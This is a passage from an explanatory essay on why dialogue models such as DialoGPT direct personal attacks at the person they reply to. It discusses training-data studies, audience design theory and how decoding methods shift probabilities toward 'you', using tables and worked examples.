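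Filtering training data may not make a model lastingly less hostile. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats left models with a durable gap in their knowledge, but notes that filtering has not given similar protection against toxicity. It cites a hypothesis that models sometimes need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. A simpler reason in the case of insults may be that, unlike dangerous biology, they don't require specialized facts. A model can put together "you have no idea what you're talking about" from words found in polite conversation.

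Developers may also have less reason than before to filter for quality. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), large models with enough training tolerate low-quality text and even benefit from it. Its tests used material such as random strings and documents with shuffled words, so they do not show that hostile text is harmless. If developers respond by keeping more of the web, later base models will learn from text closer to the unfiltered mix of what people write.

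These projects mainly measure toxicity, knowledge or general ability. A toxicity score can fall by half without showing that the remaining insults have shifted from groups to the person being addressed.

### Training the same model on angrier and calmer replies

Sheng and colleagues deliberately changed the training data. They collected 14,585 pairs of a Twitter post and a human reply, written between August 7 and October 29, 2020, on four topics: Black Lives Matter, the MeToo movement against sexual violence, veganism and working from home. They considered the first three divisive and expected them to draw more attacks than working from home. Only Black Lives Matter and MeToo directly concern marginalized groups.

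DialoGPT then wrote its own reply to every post. The team also made four fine-tuned versions of it, each trained further on the human replies to one topic. Because people and models answered the same posts, the comparison avoids the difference in context that makes the ToxiChat results hard to interpret.

The team counted only attacks aimed at the post's author. People labelled some replies, and a classifier trained on those labels judged the rest. The rates below come from the classifier.

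| Source of replies | Black Lives Matter | MeToo | Veganism | Working from home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on Twitter | 20.8% | 19.1% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| DialoGPT | 21.7% | 18.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| Tuned on Black Lives Matter | 27.5% | 24.6% | 12.4% | 7.3% |
| Tuned on MeToo | 27.3% | 25.5% | 12.1% | 6.2% |
| Tuned on veganism | 19.1% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Tuned on working from home | 11.0% | 8.9% | 4.0% | 1.9% |

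DialoGPT's replies attacked the person being answered about as often as people's replies did on the two most heated topics, but 2.6 times as often on veganism and 3.7 times as often on working from home. Its rate of attacks varied less by topic than people's did. It may follow context poorly and fall back on insults that fit any topic. The difference may also come from its training on Reddit, where people may quarrel more readily over harmless subjects than they do on Twitter. Because the original DialoGPT was not trained on these Twitter replies, the gap does not prove that it departed from its own training data.

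Sheng and colleagues found that tuning on topics with more attacks led to more attacks across topics. Among the four tuned versions, those tuned on Black Lives Matter and MeToo made roughly two to four times as many attacks on every topic as the one tuned on working from home. Compared with the original DialoGPT, though, attacks increased almost only on posts about those two movements. On working from home, the MeToo version made slightly fewer attacks than the original.

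The tuned models sometimes attacked people who posted about unrelated subjects, using language from the disputes they were tuned on. The version tuned on Black Lives Matter replies suggested that someone who wanted a better chair for video calls was "just trolling people" to raise money "for the cause". The version tuned on MeToo replies answered a post about shopping for a keyboard with "Do you even know what the word privilege is?"

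The four sets of replies differ in vocabulary and subject as well as in hostility, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the attacks. A better test would train one copy of the model on all the replies to a topic and another on the same replies with the attacks removed. The experiment also didn't count attacks on groups or absent people, so it shows that the rate of attacks on the addressee changes with the training data, but not whether the addressee's share of all hostile replies changed.

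The table allows one near-direct comparison between models and their training data, because each tuned version replied to posts on the same topic as the human replies it was tuned on. The version tuned on working from home attacked post authors at the same rate as the humans did, while each of the other three did so about a third more often than the people whose replies it was tuned on.

Leftover influence from Reddit could explain the result for veganism, where the tuned version's rate of 6.3% lies between the human rate of 4.7% and the original model's 12.0%. It doesn't explain the result for Black Lives Matter well, because the original model's rate was 21.7% and the human rate was 20.8%. A blend of the two should have stayed near 21%, but the tuned version reached 27.5%. MeToo shows the same jump. Something in training or decoding may have amplified the attacks, or the classifier may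 have wrongly flagged model responses as attacks more often than human ones.

The second possibility is serious. People also labelled 100 randomly chosen replies from the original DialoGPT on each topic, and found 16 attacks for Black Lives Matter, 10 for MeToo, four for veganism and one for working from home. On average, this is about half the classifier's rate. The classifier was trained on sets in which roughly half of the replies were attacks, and false alarms make up a larger share of a classifier's findings when real attacks are rare. The hand check did not include human replies, so it can't show whether the extra third is real.

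### The kinds of attack

The first round of hand labelling gives better evidence that DialoGPT was less sensitive to topic. The team took 300 human replies and 300 DialoGPT replies on each topic. Half of each set contained a phrase such as "you are" or "your", so the counts do not reflect the overall rate of attacks, but the mix was the same for people and the model. Annotators recorded 198 attacks in the human replies and 135 in DialoGPT's, sometimes more than one in a reply. Black Lives Matter and MeToo accounted for 90% of the human attacks and 68% of the model's.

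They sorted the attacks into accusations of ignorance, stupidity, lying or trolling, and bias, along with condescension and a category for everything else. The definition was broad enough to cover correcting someone's apostrophe as well as calling them a racist, so a reader who counted only abuse would find fewer attacks.

Sheng and colleagues found that accusations of ignorance were common from both people (62) and DialoGPT (46). People were condescending more often than DialoGPT (35 times to 10) and made more accusations of bias (25 to five). DialoGPT led only in the "other" category, 44 to 33, which includes name-calling and vulgar insults. Accusing someone of racism usually requires interpreting what they wrote about race, while name-calling requires very little interpretation. The counts are consistent with the idea that a weak grasp of context favours all-purpose insults, although annotators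 did not rate how much context each attack needed.

Some attacks on the author were also attacks on a group, such as DialoGPT's reply to a defender of Black Lives Matter, "I hate how much of a victim complex you guys have". This reply contains no slur or swear word, so a blocklist filter could remove every listed phrase from the training data and still leave many examples of this kind of contempt for a group. A reply's grammar can also make its target harder to identify. With one of the methods meant to reduce attacks, DialoGPT answered an angry post against racism with "I think she's just saying that because she's white". The study lists this as an attack on the author, though it refers to her in the third person and uses her race against her.

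### Steering the model away from attacks

The team also tried to reduce attacks while leaving the trained model as it was. Blocking single words would not have worked, since "you", "are" and "a" are harmless separately. They looked for phrases of three to five words that were typical of attacks, and for others typical of harmless replies. A phrase $u$ received a score based on how often it occurred in the labelled attacks $D_A$ and in the other labelled replies $D_B$:

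$$S(u, A) = \frac{\operatorname{count}(u, D_A) + 0.5}{\operatorname{count}(u, D_B) + 0.5}$$

They kept phrases that scored at least 5.5, and found typical harmless phrases by swapping the two counts. "You're a troll" scored 11, the score of a phrase that occurs five times in attacks and never elsewhere. A phrase that occurred three times in attacks and never elsewhere would also pass the threshold, so some phrases could be on the list by chance. The harmless phrases included "thank you for" and "you are right", so the method did not simply discourage the word "you".

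The constraint acts while the model writes its reply, one token at a time:

1. The model computes the probabilities of the next token. The decoder keeps the 40 most likely tokens and draws 10 candidates from them.
2. It joins the first candidate to the four tokens before it and averages the model's embeddings of all five. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token, with similar lists for tokens used in similar ways.
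3. It compares this average, $c$, with the attack phrases and with the harmless phrases. It accepts the candidate if $c$ is no closer to the attacks:

$$\operatorname{sim}(c, A) - \operatorname{sim}(c, B) \le 0$$

4. If the candidate fails, the decoder tries the next one. If all 10 fail, it deletes the previous token and goes back a step.

Here $\operatorname{sim}$ is the average cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Comparing meanings lets the decoder avoid insults that are close in meaning to the listed phrases but worded differently. The decoder doesn't check the first five tokens, and it stops checking after it has stepped back five times, which keeps it from getting stuck. A very short insult at the start of a reply might therefore get through.

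The team compared the constraint with fine-tuning on the working-from-home replies and with two other methods. One places a nonsense phrase, found by automated search, next to the post to make attacks less likely. The other, the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), uses a classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes. The first column of figures below shows the classifier's rates averaged over the four topics, and the second shows how many attacks people found in 400 replies.

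| Method | Attack rate, classifier | Attacks in 400 replies, hand labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original DialoGPT | 14.8% | 31 |
| Nonsense phrase | 8.4% | 22 |
| PPLM | 6.8% | 8 |
| Tuning on working from home | 6.5% | 24 |
| Decoding constraint | 4.3% | 9 |
| Tuning and constraint together | 1.8% | 12 |

Sheng and colleagues call the constraint the most effective single method. The classifier results support this, but in the hand labels it is level with PPLM. The hand labels clearly confirm the constraint's effect, but they give much weaker support to fine-tuning, since a fall from 31 attacks to 24 could easily be chance. The evidence that calmer training data reduces attacks therefore comes mainly from the classifier.

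The constraint did little harm to the replies. Annotators rated 25 replies per topic from 1 to 5, and average coherence rose from 4.3 to 4.4. The study reports that average relevance rose from 3.1 to 4.1, but its scores for the four topics average only about 3.3. PPLM's replies were less coherent, at 3.8. The constraint also added little time, as only 13% of the decoder's operations involved trying another candidate or stepping back.

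The team did not measure what happened to attacks on other targets. With the constraint, the defender of Black Lives Matter who had received the "victim complex" reply got "This is so true" instead. Agreement is harmless when the post is supportive, but if a decoder also agreed instead of retorting when a post insulted a group, it would lower the count of attacks on the post's author while endorsing the attack on the group.

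## How an audience shapes whom people attack

People on Reddit write for readers, most of whom never reply. A driver who mocks cyclists in front of other drivers can expect upvotes and similar jokes. A model generating replies for a research team has no such audience. People may insult groups partly to please an audience, which would explain why models did it less in the 2021 result. A weakness of this explanation is that models learn from text people wrote to please one another, so they can copy the insults even without an audience to please.

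### The people a speaker has in mind

Audience design began as a theory of why the same person speaks differently on different occasions. Bell (1984) argued in *Language style as audience design* that speakers are mainly responding to whoever is listening. Many linguists had thought that people spoke more formally when they paid more attention to their speech.

Bell sorted listeners by whether the speaker knows they are there, accepts them as part of the conversation, and is talking to them. All three are true of the addressee. An auditor is part of the conversation but is not being spoken to. An overhearer is known to be there but is not part of the conversation, and an eavesdropper is there without the speaker's knowledge. The psychologist Herbert Clark makes nearly the same distinctions under different names in *Using language* (1996). Both schemes are older than Reddit, so the last column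 of this table is only one way to apply them to it.

| Bell's term | Clark's term | On Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Addressee | The author of the preceding comment |
| Auditor | Side participant | Other people who have commented in the thread |
| Overhearer | Bystander | Silent readers the writer expects |
| Eavesdropper | Eavesdropper | Readers the writer does not suspect |

In Clark's example, Alan asks Barbara whether she has seen his dog while Connie, a side participant, listens. Alan has to make sure Connie understands what he is asking and that the question is for Barbara, so his remark both asks Barbara something and informs Connie that he has asked it. He has no such responsibility to Damon, who is overhearing from nearby, and could keep him from understanding by asking Barbara whether she has seen "you-know-what".

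A model's developers are like eavesdroppers on the conversations in its training data. Someone arguing on Reddit in 2009 was not writing for a team that would later use the thread to train a chatbot. Regulars in a community may refer to a group they dislike by a nickname that outsiders don't know. A model can learn what the nickname means only if the surrounding text makes the meaning clear often enough. This is another reason insults aimed at particular groups may be harder to learn than all-purpose ones.

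Bell predicted that the addressee would affect a speaker's style most, followed by auditors and then overhearers. On Reddit, this would mean that the person being answered matters more than the silent readers. But Bell's evidence came mostly from pronunciation and grammar, and often from small groups talking face to face. A Reddit reply to one person may have thousands of silent readers, who can vote on it.

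An audience can influence people who never see or hear it. Bell studied radio newsreaders in New Zealand, some of whom read the news for two or more stations from the same studios on the same day. He measured how often they simplified groups of consonants, for example by dropping the "t" in "west side". They did this less on stations whose listeners had higher social status. In most cases, he could tell from style alone which station a newsreader was on. The newsreader, the job and the building stayed the same, so the difference very probably came from the listeners each newsreader had in mind.

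People can also style their speech after a group that isn't listening, which Bell called referee design. He describes a boy in Reading, England, who had just returned to school after months of truancy and used far more nonstandard grammar with his teacher than he usually did. The boy spoke to the teacher the way his friends spoke, and Bell took this as a sign that he was distancing himself from the school.

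None of this evidence concerns insults. Bell thought audience design also covered larger choices, such as which pronoun or language to use, but choosing whom to attack goes beyond style because it changes what the speaker is claiming and about whom. The sociologist Erving Goffman comes closer to addressing this choice in *Forms of Talk* (1981). He observed that two people can talk as a display for those around them, as when a lawyer questions a witness in front of a jury. He also distinguished the target of an innuendo from the person the speaker appears to be addressing. The target might be that person, somebody else in the conversation or a bystander.

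### An insult written for other readers

The exchange about cyclists shows how the audience could change the target. Suppose the first user posts his complaint in a community for motorists, and the second replies, "Half of them can't read, full stop." The first user learns nothing new from the joke, since he has already said he dislikes cyclists. Although addressed to him, it is mostly for the other motorists, who may upvote it or add their own, and it shows them that the writer is on their side.

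Suppose the two users have the same exchange in private messages. The second might still make the joke, but with nobody else to entertain, "Yeah, they're awful" would work just as well.

Finally, suppose the first user posts the complaint in a community for cyclists. The readers now belong to the group under attack, so a reply that mocks cyclists would probably annoy them, while "You sound like a terrible driver" would please them. The complaint and the addressee haven't changed, but the most likely target is now the addressee rather than cyclists.

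A personal attack can therefore be as much of a performance as an attack on a group. An audience may encourage either kind, depending on whose side it is on. If models lacked the motive to perform, they might produce fewer insults of both kinds, and it isn't obvious that individuals would make up a larger share of the targets. The audience explanation needs a more specific assumption, such as that human readers usually reward attacks on groups, or that models can't tell which readers they are writing for.

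### Evidence from people

The amount of hostility in a conversation can stay the same while its pattern changes. Culpeper, Tantucci and Field (2025), in *Impoliteness reciprocity online*, compared closely matched sets of online and face-to-face interactions. They coded the impoliteness and used network analysis to trace how it passed between participants. The overall level differed little between the two settings, but the impoliteness was distributed significantly differently, including in the role of third parties, the way it escalated and the use of sarcasm.

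Culpeper and colleagues also found that people tended to match impoliteness with impoliteness, both online and face to face. This pattern fits insults to an absent group less well than direct insults, because the person replying has no reason to retaliate unless they belong to the group or sympathize with it. A cyclist who reads a complaint about cyclists may retaliate, while a motorist will not. A model has no group of its own, but it may learn to answer insults with insults even where a human reader would have no reason to feel attacked.

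*Network Structure, Addressivity, and Civility in Networked Publics*, a study of social media, reports that people were consistently more civil when they addressed someone. They were less civil in tightly knit networks, where most of a person's contacts also know each other. The researchers regard the first finding as support for audience design, the theory that speakers adapt their language to their audience. They suggest that close-knit groups have their own norms, which can encourage language that outsiders would find rude.

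These findings help explain the human side of the 2021 result. If people restrain themselves towards the person they are speaking to but relax among like-minded readers, more of their hostility should go to outsiders. A model that learnt the hostility but little of the restraint would insult its addressee too often. But the study measured civility, not who was insulted, so it supports only the claim that people's restraint depends on their audience.

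Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts from American news organizations and members of Congress. People shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about the writer's own side, and each additional word referring to the opposing side raised the odds of a share by 67%. Writers who want attention therefore have a reason to mention the other side. But the team counted all references to opponents, including fair criticism as well as insults, and professional accounts may behave differently from people replying to strangers on Reddit.

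Pavalanathan and Eisenstein (2015), in *Audience-Modulated Variation in Online Social Media*, found that Twitter users wrote more nonstandard words when they aimed a message at fewer people, and even more when they addressed someone local. Users evidently adjust to their intended audience even when strangers can read the message. Bell's theory would predict this, although the study was about vocabulary rather than hostility.

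### People who reply and people who keep quiet

Most people who read an offensive comment don't reply to it. Baheti and colleagues suspect that those who do are mainly sympathizers, but this remains a hypothesis because the people who stayed silent left no replies to label.

The effect could be large. Suppose 1,000 people read a comment that insults a group, and 300 of them agree with it. If 10% of those who agree reply, but only 2% of the others do, the comment gets 30 replies from people who agree and 14 from people who don't. People who agree then write about 68% of the replies, even though they are only 30% of the readers.

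A model can't scroll past. If a researcher gives it a comment, it generates a reply. It might seem to follow that a model would respond more like an average reader than like a sympathizer, and would therefore attack the commenter more often. That would be a mistake, because the model never learnt from the average reader. Its training data contains only the 44 replies. What it learns is

$$p(r \mid c, \text{someone replied})$$

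A model that copied its training data perfectly would take the sympathizers' side 68% of the time, as the people who replied did. Selection among readers shapes the training data, but doesn't by itself make a model depart from it.

Training data contains few replies to the kinds of comment people usually ignore, so a model has to extrapolate from replies to the kinds they do answer, and it may fall back on a generic insult. In the second experiment by Baheti and colleagues, the 500 test threads had no human reply after the last comment. People may have chosen to ignore some of those comments, though Baheti and colleagues don't explain why the replies were missing.

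Every post in the Twitter study by Sheng and colleagues had a human reply, yet DialoGPT still attacked people who posted about veganism and working from home far more often than human repliers did. Unanswered comments therefore can't be the only reason a model makes more personal attacks than people do.

If models reply where people would have stayed silent, they may also disagree with offensive comments more often than the people who do reply. Automatic classification of the replies in the second experiment provides some evidence of this. The study reports the shares of replies classified as agreeing or neutral, and the rest were classified as disagreeing.

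| Source of replies | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 13.8% | 79.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-3 | 18.6% | 70.2% | 11.2% |
| Blender | 24.2% | 61.8% | 14.0% |
| Reddit users | 21.0% | 74.8% | 4.2% |

With 500 replies from each source, chance could easily account for the gap between DialoGPT and Reddit users, but not for the gap between GPT-3 and Reddit users. However, the classifier was bad at recognizing when a message disagreed with the one before it (its F1 score was 0.353), so even GPT-3's figure is rough.

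Disagreement can't account for most of the hostility. Even if every disagreeing reply from GPT-3 had insulted the commenter, those replies would make up only 27% of the ones that the classifier judged offensive. Of 250 DialoGPT replies, the in-house annotators judged 65 offensive but found only 18 that disagreed with the last comment, so at least 47 of the offensive replies were neutral towards the comment or agreed with it.

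Some of those 47 may still have been personal attacks. "Are you drunk?" insults the commenter without taking a position on what they said. But the figures don't fit the idea that the model attacks commenters mainly for their prejudices, as a reader who disagreed with them might.

### A thread without its community

Reddit users usually know which community they are writing for because they can see its name and rules, and regulars remember which jokes people there liked. In the 2021 study, DialoGPT and GPT-3 did not receive the community's name, and they may not have received the title or opening post either.

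If the models saw only the comments, they usually had very little context. The totals for ToxiChat imply that at least 1,377 of its 2,000 threads have only one comment. In those threads, a model would have to infer both the topic and whose side the readers were on from that single comment.

GPT-3's prompt also gave it no identity in the discussion. The prompt labelled the speakers "U1", "U2" and so on, and the model wrote the next turn. Goffman distinguishes the person who voices words, the author who chose them, and the "principal" whose position they express. A principal often speaks for a group, as "we". Someone replying in a community for motorists is usually a motorist and can insult cyclists on behalf of the others. "U3" has no known loyalties, so the model has to infer them from the thread. A retort to one person may be easier to write for a speaker with no background, because it needs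 only an "I" and a "you". The 2021 study did not test this.

Missing information about the community doesn't automatically make a model more personal, however. Let $k$ stand for the community where comment $c$ appeared. If a model can't see $k$, the best it can do is to average over the communities where such a comment might have appeared. Among hostile replies, the probability of target $t$ is then

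$$p(t \mid c) = \sum_k p(k \mid c)\, p(t \mid c, k)$$

Suppose 80% of the hostile replies to complaints about cyclists come from motorists' communities and 20% from cyclists' communities. Motorists attack the commenter in 10% of their hostile replies, and cyclists do so in 90% of theirs. A model that has learnt these rates perfectly but has no information about which community it is replying in will attack the commenter in 26% of its hostile replies ($0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 90\%$).

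| Communities in the test | People attack the commenter | The model attacks the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Motorists only | 10% | 26% |
| Cyclists only | 90% | 26% |
| Same mix as the training data | 26% | 26% |

In the last row, the model makes personal attacks at the right overall rate but in the wrong places. The missing name can raise or lower that rate, but only when the test has a different mix of communities from the training data.

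Ten communities supplied half of ToxiChat's threads but make up a far smaller share of Reddit as a whole. If their members join in with insults to groups more often than other Reddit users do, a model that couldn't identify the community would attack groups too rarely and individuals too often. This is quite plausible for a community like r/Braincels, whose members largely shared a hostility towards women. In r/atheism, however, a comment insulting atheists might draw many personal attacks on its author, and a model without the community's name would generate too few of them.

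The team could check this with its existing threads, because the other half came from anywhere on Reddit. If an unusual mix of communities caused the shift towards individuals, the shift should be smaller in that half. The check would need no new replies or labels, only a record of each thread's source.

### Copying an audience's effects

A writer's audience affects the text, and a model can learn from those effects. Bell argued that topics and settings affect people's style because people associate them with certain kinds of listener. Football fans insult a rival team's supporters partly because other fans are reading. The resulting text contains many of these insults near the rival team's name, so a model can learn to produce them when the name comes up, without representing the fans who were reading.

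Like people, the models tend to agree more with offensive comments than with safe ones, which shows that they do pick up patterns of this kind. If Baheti and colleagues are right, the human pattern arose because people who disagreed kept quiet. The models reproduced much of this pattern even though they always produced a reply. A model can therefore reproduce an audience's effects on human conversation even when it has no audience itself.

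The generated dialogue was a weaker copy of its training data. Bell describes how many British pop singers sang in an imitation American accent. They had limited contact with Americans, so they picked up a few obvious features and often got them wrong. British listeners were satisfied because those few features were enough to suggest America. A model that learns hostility from Reddit might likewise pick up its most recognizable features, such as contempt and the word "you", but miss insults that depend on knowing what a particular community resents. Its replies would then sound like Reddit but have the wrong targets.

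GPT-3's prompt offers a small piece of evidence because it mentions multiple people on Reddit, which implies an audience of some kind. DialoGPT received no such description. Both models leaned towards attacking individuals, so the mention was evidently not enough to prevent the shift. The mention may still have reduced the shift, but the two models differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of one sentence.

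A better experiment would give one model the same comment with different descriptions of who will read the reply. In one version the readers would be members of a motorists' forum, in another members of a cycling club, and in a third only the commenter, in a private message. Since the name of a forum also reveals the topic, a fourth version should state the topic without mentioning any readers. Annotators who couldn't see the descriptions would label each hostile reply as an attack on the commenter, another participant, an absent individual or a group. People would also write replies to the same four versions, as a human baseline.

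If the model's targets changed with the readers as much as people's did, it would have learnt how audiences affect hostility, and missing information about the community would become a stronger explanation for the 2021 result. If its targets hardly changed, including the community's name in the prompt would not have helped much. The experiment would work best with a base model, because an assistant trained to avoid insults might produce too few to compare. Neither Baheti and colleagues nor Sheng and colleagues varied the stated audience, so their results can't show whether a model fails to adjust to its readers even when the prompt describes them, or only lacks that description.

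## How choosing words from probabilities can favour "you"

A model that has learnt exactly how often people insult each target can still insult individuals too often, because most decoders favour likely words. "You" is a single, very common word, while groups have many different names, such as "cyclists", "vegans" and "Democrats". A decoder that drops unlikely words may keep "you" and drop many of the names.

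### How decoders pick words

Let $p(x)$ be the model's probability that the next word is $x$. Pure sampling draws each word at random according to these probabilities, so over many replies it reproduces them, including the model's mistakes.

Greedy choice always takes the likeliest word:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x p(x)$$

Beam search looks further ahead. It keeps several partial replies, extends each by a word, and retains the ones with the highest probability so far. In this way it searches for the likeliest complete reply $r$ to a thread $c$, though it may miss it:

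$$r^* \approx \arg\max_r p(r \mid c)$$

Beam search and greedy choice can produce replies that target different people. Suppose "you" is the most likely first word, with a probability of 0.30, but the most likely way to finish a reply that starts with it has a probability of only 0.2. The most likely complete insult then has a probability of 0.06. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.10 as the first word and ends the reply nine times out of ten, the one-word reply "Yes" has a probability of 0.09. Greedy choice produces the insult, whereas beam search produces "Yes", which agrees with the commenter.

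Temperature, $t$, changes the gaps between probabilities:

$$p_t(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/t}}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^{1/t}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make likely words even more likely, and higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together.

Top-k sampling and nucleus sampling both cut off the unlikely words, then draw from the set $V$ that remains. They rescale the surviving probabilities so that they add up to 1:

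$$p'(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\sum_{x' \in V} p(x')} \quad \text{for } x \in V$$

In top-k sampling, $V$ contains the $k$ likeliest words. In nucleus sampling, also called top-p, it is the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, such as 0.9:

$$\sum_{x \in V} p(x) \ge 0.9$$

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling because no single $k$ suits every context. One or two candidate words may be enough after "the United", while hundreds could reasonably start a reply. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, likewise explains that nucleus sampling is preferable because a fixed $k$ can let in gibberish when few words are plausible and reduce variety when many are. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nucleus sampling is now the default in chat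 systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, usually after a temperature adjustment.

### An example in which "you" and the groups start level

In this example, a model is choosing the first word of a reply. "You" has a probability of 0.30 and leads to an attack on the addressee. Thirty group names have a probability of 0.01 each, and each leads to an attack on that group. Four harmless words have a probability of 0.10 each. Before decoding, attacks on the addressee and attacks on groups are therefore equally likely, with a total probability of 0.30 each.

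| Decoder | "You" | All group names | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 30% | 30% | 1 to 1 |
| Nucleus sampling at 0.9 | 33% | 22% | 1.5 to 1 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 48% | 11% | 4.3 to 1 |
| Top-k sampling, $k = 10$ | 40% | 7% | 6 to 1 |
| Greedy choice | 100% | 0% | "You" every time |

"You" and the harmless words add up to 0.70, so nucleus sampling needs 20 group names to reach 0.90 and discards the other ten. Top-k sampling has room for only five group names. A temperature of 0.7 discards nothing but shrinks small probabilities much more than large ones:

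$$\frac{0.30^{1/0.7}}{30 \times 0.01^{1/0.7}} \approx \frac{0.179}{0.042} \approx 4.3$$

The settings matter as much as the method. With $k = 40$, top-k sampling would keep all 35 words and so change nothing. A temperature of 1.5 would favour the groups by about 3.1 to 1.

Combining two methods can have a much larger effect than either alone. If the decoder applies a temperature of 0.7 and then nucleus sampling at 0.9, only four group names remain, and "you" is about 32 times as likely as all of them together. In the opposite order, "you" is about 6.4 times as likely, because the decoder selects the nucleus before the temperature lowers the names' probabilities.

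Real replies are more complicated than the example. "They" can refer to any group, so a model can write "they can't read a traffic light" without choosing a rare group name. "You" can also begin a reply that isn't an attack, such as "you're right", and personal insults can begin with many other words. The example shows only that decoding works against whichever kind of attack has its probability spread over more possible words.

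### When the thread has already named a group

In the exchange about cyclists, the first comment has already named the group, so the model doesn't have to pick one group name out of thirty. Suppose "cyclists" now has a probability of 0.30. Attacks on individuals also total 0.30, with 0.20 for "you" and 0.01 for each of ten names of celebrities and other users. The four harmless words still have 0.10 each.

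Decoding now favours the group. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 discards all ten personal names and makes an attack on cyclists 1.5 times as likely as an attack on an individual. The ratio is about 1.6 at a temperature of 0.7 and 1.25 with $k = 10$. Greedy decoding always produces an attack on cyclists.

Holtzman and colleagues found a related effect in GPT-2, the OpenAI model that DialoGPT's developers started from. For the vast majority of phrases they tested, a phrase's probability rose each time it was repeated in a text. A thread that keeps mentioning cyclists may therefore make the word more and more likely, although they tested phrases repeated over and over rather than a topic that several people were discussing.

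The same decoder can therefore push replies towards "you" in one thread and towards a group in another, so its overall effect depends on how many threads of each kind are in the test. Greedy decoding picks the most probable word, which can differ between threads, so it need not always produce personal attacks.

### Errors in the probabilities themselves

Always choosing likely words produces text unlike what people write. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 continue 5,000 web passages with each decoder, or method of choosing words. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses among at each step. They also counted how often the generated text ended by repeating the same phrase at least three times.

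| Source of text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy choice | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k, $k = 40$, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-k, $k = 40$ | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Nucleus sampling at 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so they regularly switch to less predictable, more informative words. A decoder that avoids such words would be better at stock insults than at jokes that depend on knowing a particular group. This claim about insults is an inference, because the passages were web text and nobody checked them for insults.

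Pure sampling has the opposite fault. Its text has almost twice the perplexity of human text, because the model gives too much total probability to thousands of unsuitable words. Excluding some of these words brings the text closer to what people write. The ratio of 1.5 to 1 in the first example therefore departs from the model's probabilities, but not necessarily from how people write. If the model had given the ten discarded names more probability than people would, discarding them might have corrected a mistake.

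*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why cutting off unlikely words works. It proves that discarding words below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every word the decoder draws is one that could truly occur, although some of the discarded words may have been good too.

Models also underestimate the probability of rare text. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, built an artificial language where they could calculate it. They trained a version of GPT-2 on 1.5 million web sentences and treated its output as the language. They then trained other models on a million sentences of that output and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones.

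The new models gave unfamiliar sentences too little probability, and the error was worse for rarer sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error but did not remove it. The models also gave too much probability to nonsense that LeBrun and colleagues made by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing words at random. Common sentences did not gain the probability that rare ones lost.

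This error wouldn't make a model insult its addressee more often, but it could still raise the share of hostile replies aimed at the addressee. Suppose people write a stock personal insult in 1% of replies and a rarer insult to a group in 0.1%. If the model gives the personal insult 90% of the probability it should have and the group insult only 60%, both become less common, but the ratio between them rises from 10:1 to 15:1. Nucleus sampling may then discard much of the nonsense and share its probability among the remaining words, including "you".

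LeBrun and colleagues also found that, after about five passes through the data, a model recovered the probabilities of its training sentences almost perfectly but still underestimated those of new sentences. Stock insults such as "You're a troll" recur word for word on Reddit, so a model might learn them better than it learns to make up an insult about a particular group. This is only a suggestion, since a sentence in the artificial language could be rare simply because it was long.

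### Decoding, bias and toxicity

Decoding affects how negatively models write about groups. In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 and the similar model GPT-Neo openings such as "The man worked as" and "The gay person was known for". They generated 100 continuations of each opening at many settings of top-k, nucleus sampling and temperature. They then used classifiers to check each text for negative sentiment and for low regard for the group it mentioned.

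Settings that produced more varied text also produced more negative text, with correlations above 0.83 on one set of openings and above 0.90 on the other. As the nucleus threshold rose, the share of GPT-Neo's texts showing low regard for Christians increased from 14.2% to 34.9%, and for atheists from 37.6% to 45.5%. The gap between the two groups shrank from 23.4 points to 10.6 because the share increased more for Christians.

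This fits the idea that narrowing the choice of words reduces hostility towards groups. But every opening already specified a person or a group, and the model had no one to reply to, so the experiment can't show whether personal attacks replaced negative remarks about groups. Narrowing the choice of words can also produce prejudiced text. At a threshold of 0.2, one continuation of "the woman worked as a" began with "prostitute", while the man in the corresponding continuation was a mechanic.

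The context can reverse the effect of decoding on toxicity, much as it does in the invented examples. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) tested the models GPT-2 and CTRL on 5,000 ordinary story prompts and 5,000 toxic ones. The toxic prompts came from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of web sentences cut in half for a model to complete. An automatic service scored the toxicity of the text the models generated.

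On story prompts, toxicity changed little as the nucleus threshold rose, then increased once the threshold reached 0.9 for GPT-2 and 0.8 for CTRL. Xu and colleagues concluded that the toxic words were among the least likely 10% or 20%. On toxic prompts, toxic words were among the most likely, and the trends reversed. Beam search, which concentrates on likely text, made these completions more toxic, especially with more beams.

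At least half of the threads in the 2021 Reddit study end in a comment that a classifier judged offensive, so they resemble the toxic prompts. In such threads, decoding may reinforce the existing hostility instead of removing it. If the comment attacked a group, the most probable hostile reply may well attack the same group. Xu and colleagues scored toxicity but not targets, so they did not test whether this happens.

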